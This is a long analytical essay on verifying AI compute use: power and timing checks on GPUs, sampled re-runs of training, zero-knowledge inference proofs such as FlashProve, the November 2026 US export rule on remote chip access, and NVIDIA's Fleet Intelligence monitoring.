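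Even a 6% margin could let a large operator hide too much computation. Running at peak for 90 days, 100,000 H100s could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the A100 result applied to them, up to 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations could be hidden. That is below a 10²⁶ threshold, but at the same rate the hidden total would pass the threshold in less than seven months. Baker and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a small fraction of the world's AI compute might fall within the margin of error of such sensors.

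These fleet figures are only a rough guide, since Kimpson and colleagues tested one chip model and have no formula for many chips. An operator can spread declared work across a fleet in many ways, and each way leaves different gaps. A real meter might also do worse than their experiment, which used the GPU's own energy counter. A meter on the power feed would also record cooling and power-supply losses, making the overhead less certain. The clock speed hardly changed during their tests of declared work, so an operator free to vary it could widen the range further.

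But the formula uses only total energy. A verifier might learn more from how power rises and falls over time, because a real chip can't change its power draw arbitrarily fast.

A cloud provider that runs the driver is better placed than this verifier because it can keep control of the clock, as the cluster in the study did, and read tensor activity as well as power. If the tenant runs the driver, the provider has about the same limits as the verifier. Confidential mode limits the provider further, because it can re-run the work only if the tenant hands over the code and data that the mode protects.

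### Timing the answers to puzzles

Monfared and colleagues propose giving the chip a task and timing the answer. The method is meant to work even if neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy, so it relies only on the clock of the challenger, the party that sends the tasks.

The challenger creates a puzzle that includes a fresh random number, so that no one can work out the answer in advance, then sends it to the GPU and starts a timer. When the answer arrives, the challenger checks that it is correct and compares the time taken with the time an otherwise idle GPU would need. If other work is competing for the same circuits, the answer should arrive late.

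Different puzzles load different parts of the chip. In one, the chip must find an input whose hash falls below a target value. The best known method is to try inputs one after another, and each attempt uses about a megabyte of memory, so this puzzle keeps both the processing units and the memory busy.

A second puzzle tests how fast the GPU can do calculations in sequence. The GPU squares a number, takes the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, and repeats this a set number of times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The large number is the product of two secret primes, and without them there is no known shortcut. The GPU also returns a short proof that lets the challenger check the result without repeating all the steps.

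The puzzle most relevant to AI work uses the tensor cores. The GPU multiplies two large random matrices, A and B, and hashes the product, C. It repeats this with new pairs until a hash falls below the target. The challenger checks the successful product by choosing a random list of numbers, r, and comparing A × (B × r) with C × r. A wrong product passes one such check at most half the time, so it passes five checks, each with a new r, at most 1 time in 32.

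Checking a result takes far less computation than producing it. The tests on an H100 used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. Multiplying two of them takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, while five checks of the product take about 3 × 10¹⁰. Two correct floating-point calculations can differ slightly because of rounding, so the challenger must either accept small differences or use exact whole-number arithmetic.

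### How sensitive the puzzles are

Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles alongside language models of different sizes. On a T4, a small data-centre GPU, a model that used about 2 gigabytes of memory moderately delayed the hash puzzle, and one that used about 9 gigabytes delayed it more. The squaring puzzle was slowed mainly by models that used the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. On the H100, the matrix puzzle slowed most alongside models that heavily used the tensor cores. A challenger could therefore compare the puzzles' delays to learn something about which part of the chip is busy.

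Solving the hash or matrix puzzle is partly luck, so a single late answer means little. If a free GPU takes 10 seconds per puzzle on average, 20 puzzles should take 200 seconds, but the statistical test that Monfared and colleagues describe has to allow about 279 seconds to limit false alarms to 5%. Under the standard assumptions of independent puzzles and no network delay, I calculate that a GPU whose answers took 42% longer than normal would fail that test only about half the time, while one that took twice as long would fail more than nine times in ten. The squaring puzzle's timing is much more predictable, so it needs fewer samples.

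The puzzles also take a lot of compute. At a difficulty of 10, one of the settings tested, the matrix puzzle by definition requires 2¹⁰ matrix multiplications on average, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. One sample would therefore take an H100 more than a minute at its full 16-bit speed. In ten-minute tests, running any of the three puzzles continuously increased power draw, took up a significant amount of memory and noticeably slowed the language model sharing the GPU, so a provider would be using capacity that its tenant had paid for.

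That overhead could be acceptable on a chip that is supposed to be idle. The challenger can set the difficulty so that answering on time requires a certain share of the GPU, which leaves less for anything else. In compute accounting, an operator could in principle run puzzles during hours that it can't otherwise explain, though this would waste electricity.

### Checking what is in memory

A fourth test avoids most of the continuous computing. The challenger fills part of the GPU's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, it sends fresh random numbers and asks for a hash that depends on both those numbers and the stored data. The GPU returns the hash quickly if it still holds the data, but takes longer if it has to retrieve them from the server's main memory over a slower connection.

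Monfared and colleagues tested this with 60 gigabytes of data on an H100. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the server's main memory than when they were in the GPU's memory, so the two cases were easy to tell apart. They remained distinguishable when the challenger connected over a network. When the team ran a 72-billion-parameter language model on the same GPU, the model and the test data did not both fit, so some of the data spilled into the server's memory and the answers came late.

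With checks at random intervals of up to two minutes, the test used almost no extra power and barely slowed a model that fitted in the remaining memory. But the test takes up 60 gigabytes, three quarters of the memory on a standard 80-gigabyte H100. A tenant who rented the GPU for a large model could not give up that much, and a tenant with a small model could run it in the remaining 20 gigabytes without affecting the test's answer. The test therefore suits chips that should be idle or lightly used better than chips rented for demanding work.

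### Why the results are indicators

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators rather than proof of what a GPU did. A correct answer shows only that some hardware solved the puzzle. A late answer could result from competing work, network delays, or sending the puzzle to another machine. None of the tests counts the operations in the competing work or distinguishes training from inference.

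The team has also not set thresholds for particular chips or measured how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss real activity. Their histograms show clear differences under the conditions they tested, but a provider would need error rates from its own machines before acting on a result.

The challenger also has difficulty knowing which GPU answered. GPU models round numbers in slightly different ways, and Monfared and colleagues suggest using these differences to detect a puzzle solved on the wrong model, but the differences don't identify individual chips. An operator with a second, undeclared H100 could use it to answer puzzles meant for the first, so the challenger would still need a complete register of chips.

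If a provider has handed a GPU over to a tenant, the tenant would also have to agree to install the test program and reserve capacity for it. Monfared and colleagues suggest that timing tests could fill some of the gaps left by confidential mode, but acknowledge that response times may reveal something about the tenant's workload. Adding random delays would protect the tenant better but would make the measurements less informative.

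## Re-running work and cryptographic proofs

A verifier can check what a chip computed for declared work by repeating part of the work and comparing the results, or by asking for a cryptographic proof. Power readings and timing puzzles can't establish this. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes policing large training runs by repeating samples of them.

### Fingerprints from the chip

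During training, each chip holds some of the model's parameters (weights), which change at every step. In Shavit's scheme, firmware interrupts the chip at random moments, copies the weights to the developer's storage and records a hash of the copy. The firmware keeps the hash in memory that only it can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments are random because a developer who knew them in advance could swap in fake weights just before each copy.

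The developer also keeps a record of each training run: the data in the order they were used in training, the settings, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model saved during the run. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of all the chips the developer owns. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For every hash, the developer must provide a training record that leads to the matching weights.

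Sampling chips lets the inspectors find runs that the developer never declared, which they would miss if they only repeated declared jobs. But the firmware has to find the weights in the chip's memory, and Shavit knew of no simple way for it to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore stay exempt from inspection.

### How many chips to inspect

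Suppose 1% of the logs belong to a hidden run. One randomly chosen log misses the run with probability 0.99, and 300 logs all miss it with probability

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding the hidden run. That chance depends on the run's share of the logs, so 300 samples work about as well for a million logs as for 30,000.

A chip in the hidden run might, by chance, have no snapshot. Shavit suggests taking one every ten days on average, so the probability that a chip has at least one snapshot after 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. If the hidden run used 1% of the chips throughout those 30 days, the possibility of missing snapshots raises the chance that 300 inspections fail to detect it from 4.9% to 5.7%.

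A run of a given size makes up a smaller share of a larger fleet, so catching it takes more inspections. Shavit considers a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year at peak speed. To have a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors would need to make 60 inspections a year in a fleet of 100,000 chips and about 6,000 in a fleet of ten million. Assuming peak speed is cautious because at 40% utilisation the developer would need 2.5 times as many chips, which would make the run easier to find. The verifier therefore doesn't have to measure utilisation.

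Snapshots taken before a run passes the legal limit do not show a violation, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs at least twice the limit. He also estimates how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. Catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors doing 1,000 each. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

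### Repeating a segment of training

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original. Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, a method for showing that someone really trained a model. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊ₖ, which are k training steps apart. It loads the earlier one, trains on the recorded data for k steps and gets its own version, W′ᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if the two results are close enough:

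‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε.

Re-running 60 randomly chosen segments of a 1,000-segment record takes 6% of the original compute. If 50 of the 1,000 are false, the check has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance of finding it is 6%.

Researchers have already forged records that pass the original proof-of-learning test. Shavit's verifier must catch a stronger forger, who knows the true record and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the training. He suggests requiring every run to start from random weights generated from a known seed, so that a developer can't present one long run as several short ones. Chips could also log a hash of the data and settings before training begins, when the developer can't yet know what weights the snapshots will contain. Logging the data in advance is difficult for reinforcement learning, because the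 model generates training data during the run. Two years later, Baker and colleagues' list of open problems still included testing for code and data designed to fool partial re-runs.

### Why repeated calculations differ

The tolerance ε is necessary because honest re-runs rarely give identical numbers. Computers round floating-point results after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. According to an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), hosted models give different answers to the same prompt mainly because batch sizes change.

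In training, small differences between the original run and the re-run grow from step to step. Re-running short segments allows a tighter tolerance, but the developer then has to save more checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes. A loose tolerance leaves room for cheating. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that an operator could use that room to hide messages in a model's output or to run undeclared requests alongside declared ones.

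Cankaya found that most of this variation in inference is predictable. With the same GPU model, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size, two runs matched to the last bit, even on A100s from different cloud companies. The exceptions were certain kernels for compressed models, in which parallel parts of the calculation add their results in whatever order they finish. An operator would mainly have to record the batch size for each forward pass, since the other conditions rarely change. Alternatively, the operator could use kernels that give the same result at every batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for Thinking Machines' version, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own.

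The verifier may not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models, including the A100 and H100. Cankaya tested it mostly on single blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model, but also on one complete forward pass.

A verifier can reproduce the results exactly and still miss hidden work. Batch size did not affect the results when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so a verifier could not use them to detect an undeclared request in the batch. Cankaya also tested only inference, so training checks still need a tolerance for numerical differences.

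Other methods allow for some noise and look for differences too large for noise to cause. MATS, a research mentoring programme, lists one called Activation-DiFR, which compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal values. It can detect almost without error whether a provider has compressed the model to 4-bit numbers, using only two output tokens.

### A place to repeat the work

To repeat a segment, someone has to load the developer's weights, data and code. No developer would hand these to a rival government, and few tenants would give them to their cloud provider. Shavit proposes doing this on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world.

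The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the training record. Later, the developer brings the record itself into a verification cluster, where software confirms that it matches the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments of training and checks that the agreed rules were followed. Only the outcome of these checks leaves the cluster. The cluster can be much smaller than the one that trained the model because it re-runs only samples of the training.

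Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Each side has to rule out tampering by the other, and the cluster's hardware has to be similar enough to the original for the results to be comparable. Cankaya's program could ease the hardware requirement for inference by letting the verifier use simpler processors, but these would still hold the developer's weights. If both sides trust the chip manufacturer, attested execution in a TEE is a cheaper option.

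### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. For a hosted model, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It can then send an answer with a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the customer's prompt. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, answer and proof can check the result without trusting the operator or the chip's manufacturer.

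Many proof systems check a model's matrix multiplications with a method called sumcheck, which works because each entry in a matrix product is a sum. In each round, the checker sends a random challenge, and the prover's reply halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A false total almost certainly leads to a contradiction. In practice, the prover derives the challenges from a hash of its earlier messages, so the two sides don't have to communicate during the proof. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

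These proofs have become much faster. On 2 November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released FlashProve, built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. One H100 proves about 110 tokens per second. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

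FlashProve still needs roughly 70–95 times the GPU time that vLLM takes to process the same text. A provider that proved every request would need dozens of extra GPUs for each one serving customers. Random audits would take far less GPU time. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its requests, a checker who picked 300 answers at random after receiving them would have a 95% chance of catching it. At FlashProve's speed, 300 proofs of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 47 minutes.

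A competing system, described by Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves longer texts but does not hide the weights:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check that proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
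| Proving time compared with serving | About 70–95 times, against vLLM | 41–50 times, against Sable's own serving software |
| Random choice of tokens | Not checked | Checked |
| Weights stay secret | Yes | No |

The overheads are not directly comparable because vLLM is well tuned and serves the ordinary model, while Sable's serving software runs a special integer version. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

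Both systems prove integer calculations, but providers normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary serving matched the integer model's preferred token at every position. Solberg cites figures showing that FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text, and reports 13.7% for Sable. A provider would have to serve the integer version or accept a looser check. FlashProve offers a looser check, but that check doesn't establish how the provider generated the text.

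*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to avoid this problem by proving ordinary floating-point inference, including random sampling. Song is an independent researcher and the paper has not been peer-reviewed, so the claim needs outside testing.

Methods that need less computation give up some certainty. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adapts protocols for private computation and reports a forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model that is about 15 times faster than with the leading zero-knowledge method. That comparison predates FlashProve.

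### Where the proving time goes

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured six proof systems and found that no single operation dominated all of them. Proofs use exact arithmetic on integers of 31 to 256 bits, whereas AI chips are fast because they use short, approximate numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model used 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, about 200 times the size of the model at 16 bits. It fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handled one layer at a time.

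In fine-tuning, the work needed to tie the proof to the model's fixed weights stayed nearly constant as text length increased from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the work needed to handle intermediate values grew. Reusing the work on the fixed weights would therefore help most with short texts.

Speeding up one operation may achieve little by itself. If an operation takes 60% of the proving time and a new chip makes it ten times faster, the whole proof still takes 46% as long as before. Xia and colleagues see possible gains from matching each operation to suitable hardware: custom chips for elliptic-curve arithmetic, streaming processors for hashing, and AI accelerators for integer matrix multiplication. But the hardware must first have enough memory. A 13-billion-parameter fine-tuning test failed on a 40-gigabyte GPU and finished on an 80-gigabyte one. Of the 20 accelerator designs they reviewed,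 only three had results for any machine-learning task, and none of those results involved a language model.

Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Proving a LoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it. At that overhead, the 60,000 H100s in Heim and colleagues' example would need almost 250 years to prove their 90-day training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but the proof doesn't show how many steps there were.

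### What a valid proof leaves out

An operator can prove that its declared work ran correctly and still have run other work. Suppose it has 1,000 GPUs, used 300 of them to produce last month's answers, and proves that every answer was computed correctly. The verifier can't tell from the proofs what the other 700 GPUs did. It can't confirm the figure of 300 either, because the proofs cover inputs and outputs and do not record which chips did the work or for how long. To look for undeclared work, the verifier still needs compute accounting and a register of chips.

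Proving also creates a large new workload. An operator could claim that most of its fleet was busy generating proofs, and the verifier would have to check that claim too. Readings of tensor-core activity might help with this check if the verifier trusts them, since proof software made almost no use of tensor cores until recently.

Anthropic suggests that regulators could use FlashProve to check commitments about how a company allocates its computing capacity, according to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando un* (2026). Proofs could support a promise to do at least a certain amount of work, because each new answer requires a known calculation, but they could not show that the company did no additional work.

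### Customers checking the provider

Customers of a hosted model may also need to verify what the provider runs. The provider could substitute a cheaper model, compress the model more than advertised or shorten its reasoning, and the answers might still look good. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* considered proof of a model's version feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Such proof would also let an outside evaluator confirm that customers get the model it tested.

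The customer needs to get the model's commitment from an independent source. If the provider supplies both the commitment and the proof, the proof shows only that some fixed model answered. Ticong also advises customers to check which tokens a proof covers. FlashProve's main benchmark checked one token per request, although checking the whole reply did not measurably change the speed.

Verifying a bill is harder than verifying which model ran. Customers can count the tokens in a visible answer, but providers also charge for reasoning that customers may never see. FlashProve doesn't prove the token count, because a reply that the provider cuts short still passes as a complete, shorter one. Sable proves every generated token and the stopping rule, which establishes the count, but the checker has to see the tokens. Song claims to prove replies without disclosing hidden reasoning. Even a proven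 count would not show that the bill was justified, because a provider could let a model reason for longer than the question required.

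## Laws and cases: what providers have been made to check

Governments have so far asked for much simpler evidence than re-runs or proofs. The newest US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, depends on who owns a customer and how many chips that customer can use. Earlier rules were mostly based on the amount of computation in a training run, and they required AI developers to report it.

### Earlier thresholds

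Executive Order 14110 set one threshold for training runs, at 10²⁶ operations, and another for hardware. Anyone who owned a cluster in one data centre with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. The hardware threshold equals 100,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ operations per second each.

The order had also led the Commerce Department to propose a rule for cloud providers in January 2024. US providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. To report them, a provider would have needed to be able to tell when a customer was training such a model. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

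The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then has to notify the European Commission. A developer knows its own utilisation and number format, so it can calculate its training compute far more accurately than its cloud provider can. The Commission has to rely on the developer's figure unless it investigates.

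US export controls instead regulate the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The controls depend on the buyer's ownership as well as its location. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that a company headquartered in China needs a licence even for a subsidiary elsewhere.

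Renting chips was much less restricted than buying them. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them from a data centre in a third country, and BIS had advised that selling computing capacity as a service was outside its rules. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the distribution of chips worldwide, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

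### The rule of November 2026

The new rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication while BIS still collects comments. According to the National Law Review (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips or servers if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that gives a company from a listed country access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as coming from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

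BIS adds up the capacity of separate data centres that share resources and workloads as a single system. Otherwise, a provider could stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre abroad starts renting capacity above the threshold to a company from a listed country, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips. The operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that there is no exception for data centres run by US companies. A provider could presumably also need a licence if a Chinese company bought a tenant that already rented 1,000 H100s, even if the chips and the work stayed the same.

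Operators already providing this much capacity have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that those who do not may face restrictions on future exports.

Under the rule, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether any of their customers come from listed countries, and BIS expects the suppliers to keep records of the answers. If a data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

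The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Recipients with a US parent company are exempt, but their suppliers must file monthly reports giving the product, quantity, TPP, destination and companies involved. These reports resemble the register of chips that compute accounting starts from, but they don't show whether a chip is still at its destination a year later.

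### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. With the round figure used so far for the H100's 16-bit peak, that gives

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP.

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. The threshold therefore equals

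12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s,

which matches the estimate by TechCrunch that The Vanguard USA cites. A chip with three times the H100's TPP would reach it with 250. If 750 H100s ran at 40% utilisation for a year, they would perform

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is just under the EU's threshold for one model, and reaching 10²⁶ at that rate would take more than ten years. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a company to order more than twice as much without a licence.

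TPP removes the two terms that cause most of the trouble in the FLOP formula. A provider can work it out from its contracts and the manufacturer's datasheet without knowing a tenant's utilisation or number format. It is a measure of capacity, however, and can rank tenants very differently from a measure of work. All the tenants in these examples come from listed countries:

| What the tenant rents | TPP | FLOP in a year | Above the threshold? |
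|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s, used at 60% | 11.2 million | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 800 H100s, used at 5% | 12.8 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, used at 40% | 12.8 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, used at 40% | 11.2 million at each | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | No |

The first tenant does ten times as much work as the second, but only the second puts its provider over the limit. TPP also doesn't account for rental length, so 800 chips rented for a month count the same as 800 rented for three years.

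The last row shows the structuring problem that Heim and colleagues described, here under a rule that counts chips. The tenant gets almost 10²⁶ FLOP a year, but each provider sees a customer below the threshold. If the tenant trained one model across several of the providers' sites, BIS might argue that the sites were linked because they shared a workload. A provider would have to know what the tenant was running to anticipate that argument.

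How to count several customers at one site is also unclear. Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s would exceed the threshold together but not individually. The National Law Review describes access provided to "a company", and Katten advises operators to track capacity for each group of related customers. WilmerHale instead describes the total that companies covered by the rule receive, which could mean adding the two companies' rentals together. A cautious operator would combine them until BIS clarifies this.

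Confidential computing doesn't stop a provider from checking the threshold, because the provider can count the chips in a contract and look up who owns the customer without seeing what the customer runs.

### Clauses that depend on purpose

Providers can't check compliance with some parts of the rule by counting alone. The first part covers customers that aren't from a listed country but train models for, or supply models to, a company that is. Suppose a Singaporean-owned start-up in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia and trains a model for a client in Shanghai. The provider would find nothing wrong when it checked the start-up's ownership, but the rental would need a licence if the provider knew about the client.

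The detection methods in earlier sections would help little here. A classifier could show the provider that the start-up is training something, but the start-up would probably admit that anyway. A GPU's power draw and memory use don't depend on who receives the finished model, so the evidence has to come from contracts, company records and the customer's own statements. Katten therefore advises data-centre owners to get written declarations of what customers will use the chips for, including model training, and to include in the contract the right to audit and suspend those customers.

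Commercial recommender systems are exempt from the licence requirement. WilmerHale quotes the definition, which covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the systems behind online shops and social media feeds. Systems that generate text, images, software or other new content don't qualify. To use the exemption, the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks the supplier carried out.

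Checking that a tenant uses the chips *exclusively* for recommendations means accounting for all of its work, so one recorded hour of ordinary recommendation traffic would not be enough. Telling training from inference would not be enough either, since companies train recommender systems too. The published classification experiments did not test whether outside readings can distinguish a recommender from a language model. A monitor like Kimpson's, trained only on permitted work, would suit this check better if the recommendation software rarely changed.

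The exemption may also be narrower than its text suggests. Katten found that it conflicts with the rule's introduction, which allows operators serving recommender systems to continue for 90 days and then requires a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

An older provision raises a problem of measurement. BIS says that exporters already need a licence if a company from a listed country is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its "total compute". That could refer to capacity or to work done. Take a data centre with 1,000 H100s, of which a Chinese company rents 450 and runs them at 40% utilisation, while other tenants run the remaining 550 at 20%. The Chinese company has 45% of the capacity but performs

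(450 × 0.4) ÷ (450 × 0.4 + 550 × 0.2) ≈ 62%

of the arithmetic. Under the first reading the provider needs only its contracts. Under the second it needs trustworthy utilisation figures for every tenant, which it would not have for tenants on bare metal.

### Whether BIS may regulate renting

The dispute over the rule's legal basis starts from BIS's earlier advice. WilmerHale quotes BIS as saying that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. The new rule appears to regulate that same service.

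BIS also used to support the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power by extending export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale takes BIS's support for the bill as a sign that the agency thought it needed new legislation. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

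BIS's answer is that the rule attaches to chips, which it undoubtedly controls, and treats renting them to the wrong customer as a prohibited use. The rule's text, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS has long restricted what buyers may do with exported goods, so the argument is not far-fetched. It looks weakest for a data centre that already owns its chips and ships nothing. WilmerHale could not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

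NVIDIA supports the rule but evidently sees the same weakness in it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company will apply the rule worldwide and has urged Congress to give it a statutory basis.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based data-centre company with facilities in Malaysia. US authorities are investigating whether it broke export controls, and Martin writes that it is suspected of smuggling GPUs into China. The allegations are unproven, and Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation.

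NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) summarises a timeline of the case that the Commerce and Justice Departments published in November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after monitoring for diverted chips turned up suspicious activity. It asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In 2025, officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive at the time, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. By June 2025, NVIDIA had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

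All the evidence in this timeline comes from sales records, a site visit and an interview. The departments did not mention any readings from the chips. Such readings might have helped with a smuggling case, because a chip that had been moved to China would no longer respond from Malaysia. They would have helped less with remote use, because a Chinese company could rent the chips while they stayed at the location listed in the sales records. Under BIS's earlier advice, that rental might have been legal.

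### What Fleet Intelligence collects

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service. When NVIDIA described the service in December 2025, it was optional, and NVIDIA stressed that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. NVIDIA says the service now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small part of the total, since Baker and colleagues assumed 4 million H100s alone when they estimated the cost of replacing flawed chips. BIS will use the service's records in audits, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

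The service uses an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends readings to NVIDIA. The readings cover the GPU's power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory and error events, as well as the server's processor, disk and network use (NVIDIA, 2026). According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent sends these readings repeatedly, but sends details of the machine itself once, and again only if they change. The agent's source code is public, so operators can check what it collects.

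The service also checks each GPU's identity and firmware, using the attestation process described earlier. NVIDIA says the service does this daily or on demand.

These checks work only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, so H100s and H200s can send readings, but their identity cannot be verified this way. NVIDIA's *DEB Installation* also restricts the checks to machines that are not in confidential-computing mode. For a GPU in that mode, a provider would need another way to pass the attestation report to NVIDIA or BIS.

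The agent runs on the server's own operating system, and whoever has administrator rights there controls it. NVIDIA's *Usage* gives the commands for stopping the agent and for removing the machine from the service. On a bare-metal rental, the provider would therefore need the tenant's cooperation to keep the agent running. NVIDIA would notice if a GPU stopped reporting, but the GPU could be broken, switched off, rented to an uncooperative tenant or on its way to another country. *Usage* also explains that the operator types in the name of the "compute zone" to which a machine belongs, so the label shows only what the operator declares. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are. NVIDIA does plan to keep inspecting customers' sites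 after shipment.

### Location, identity and use

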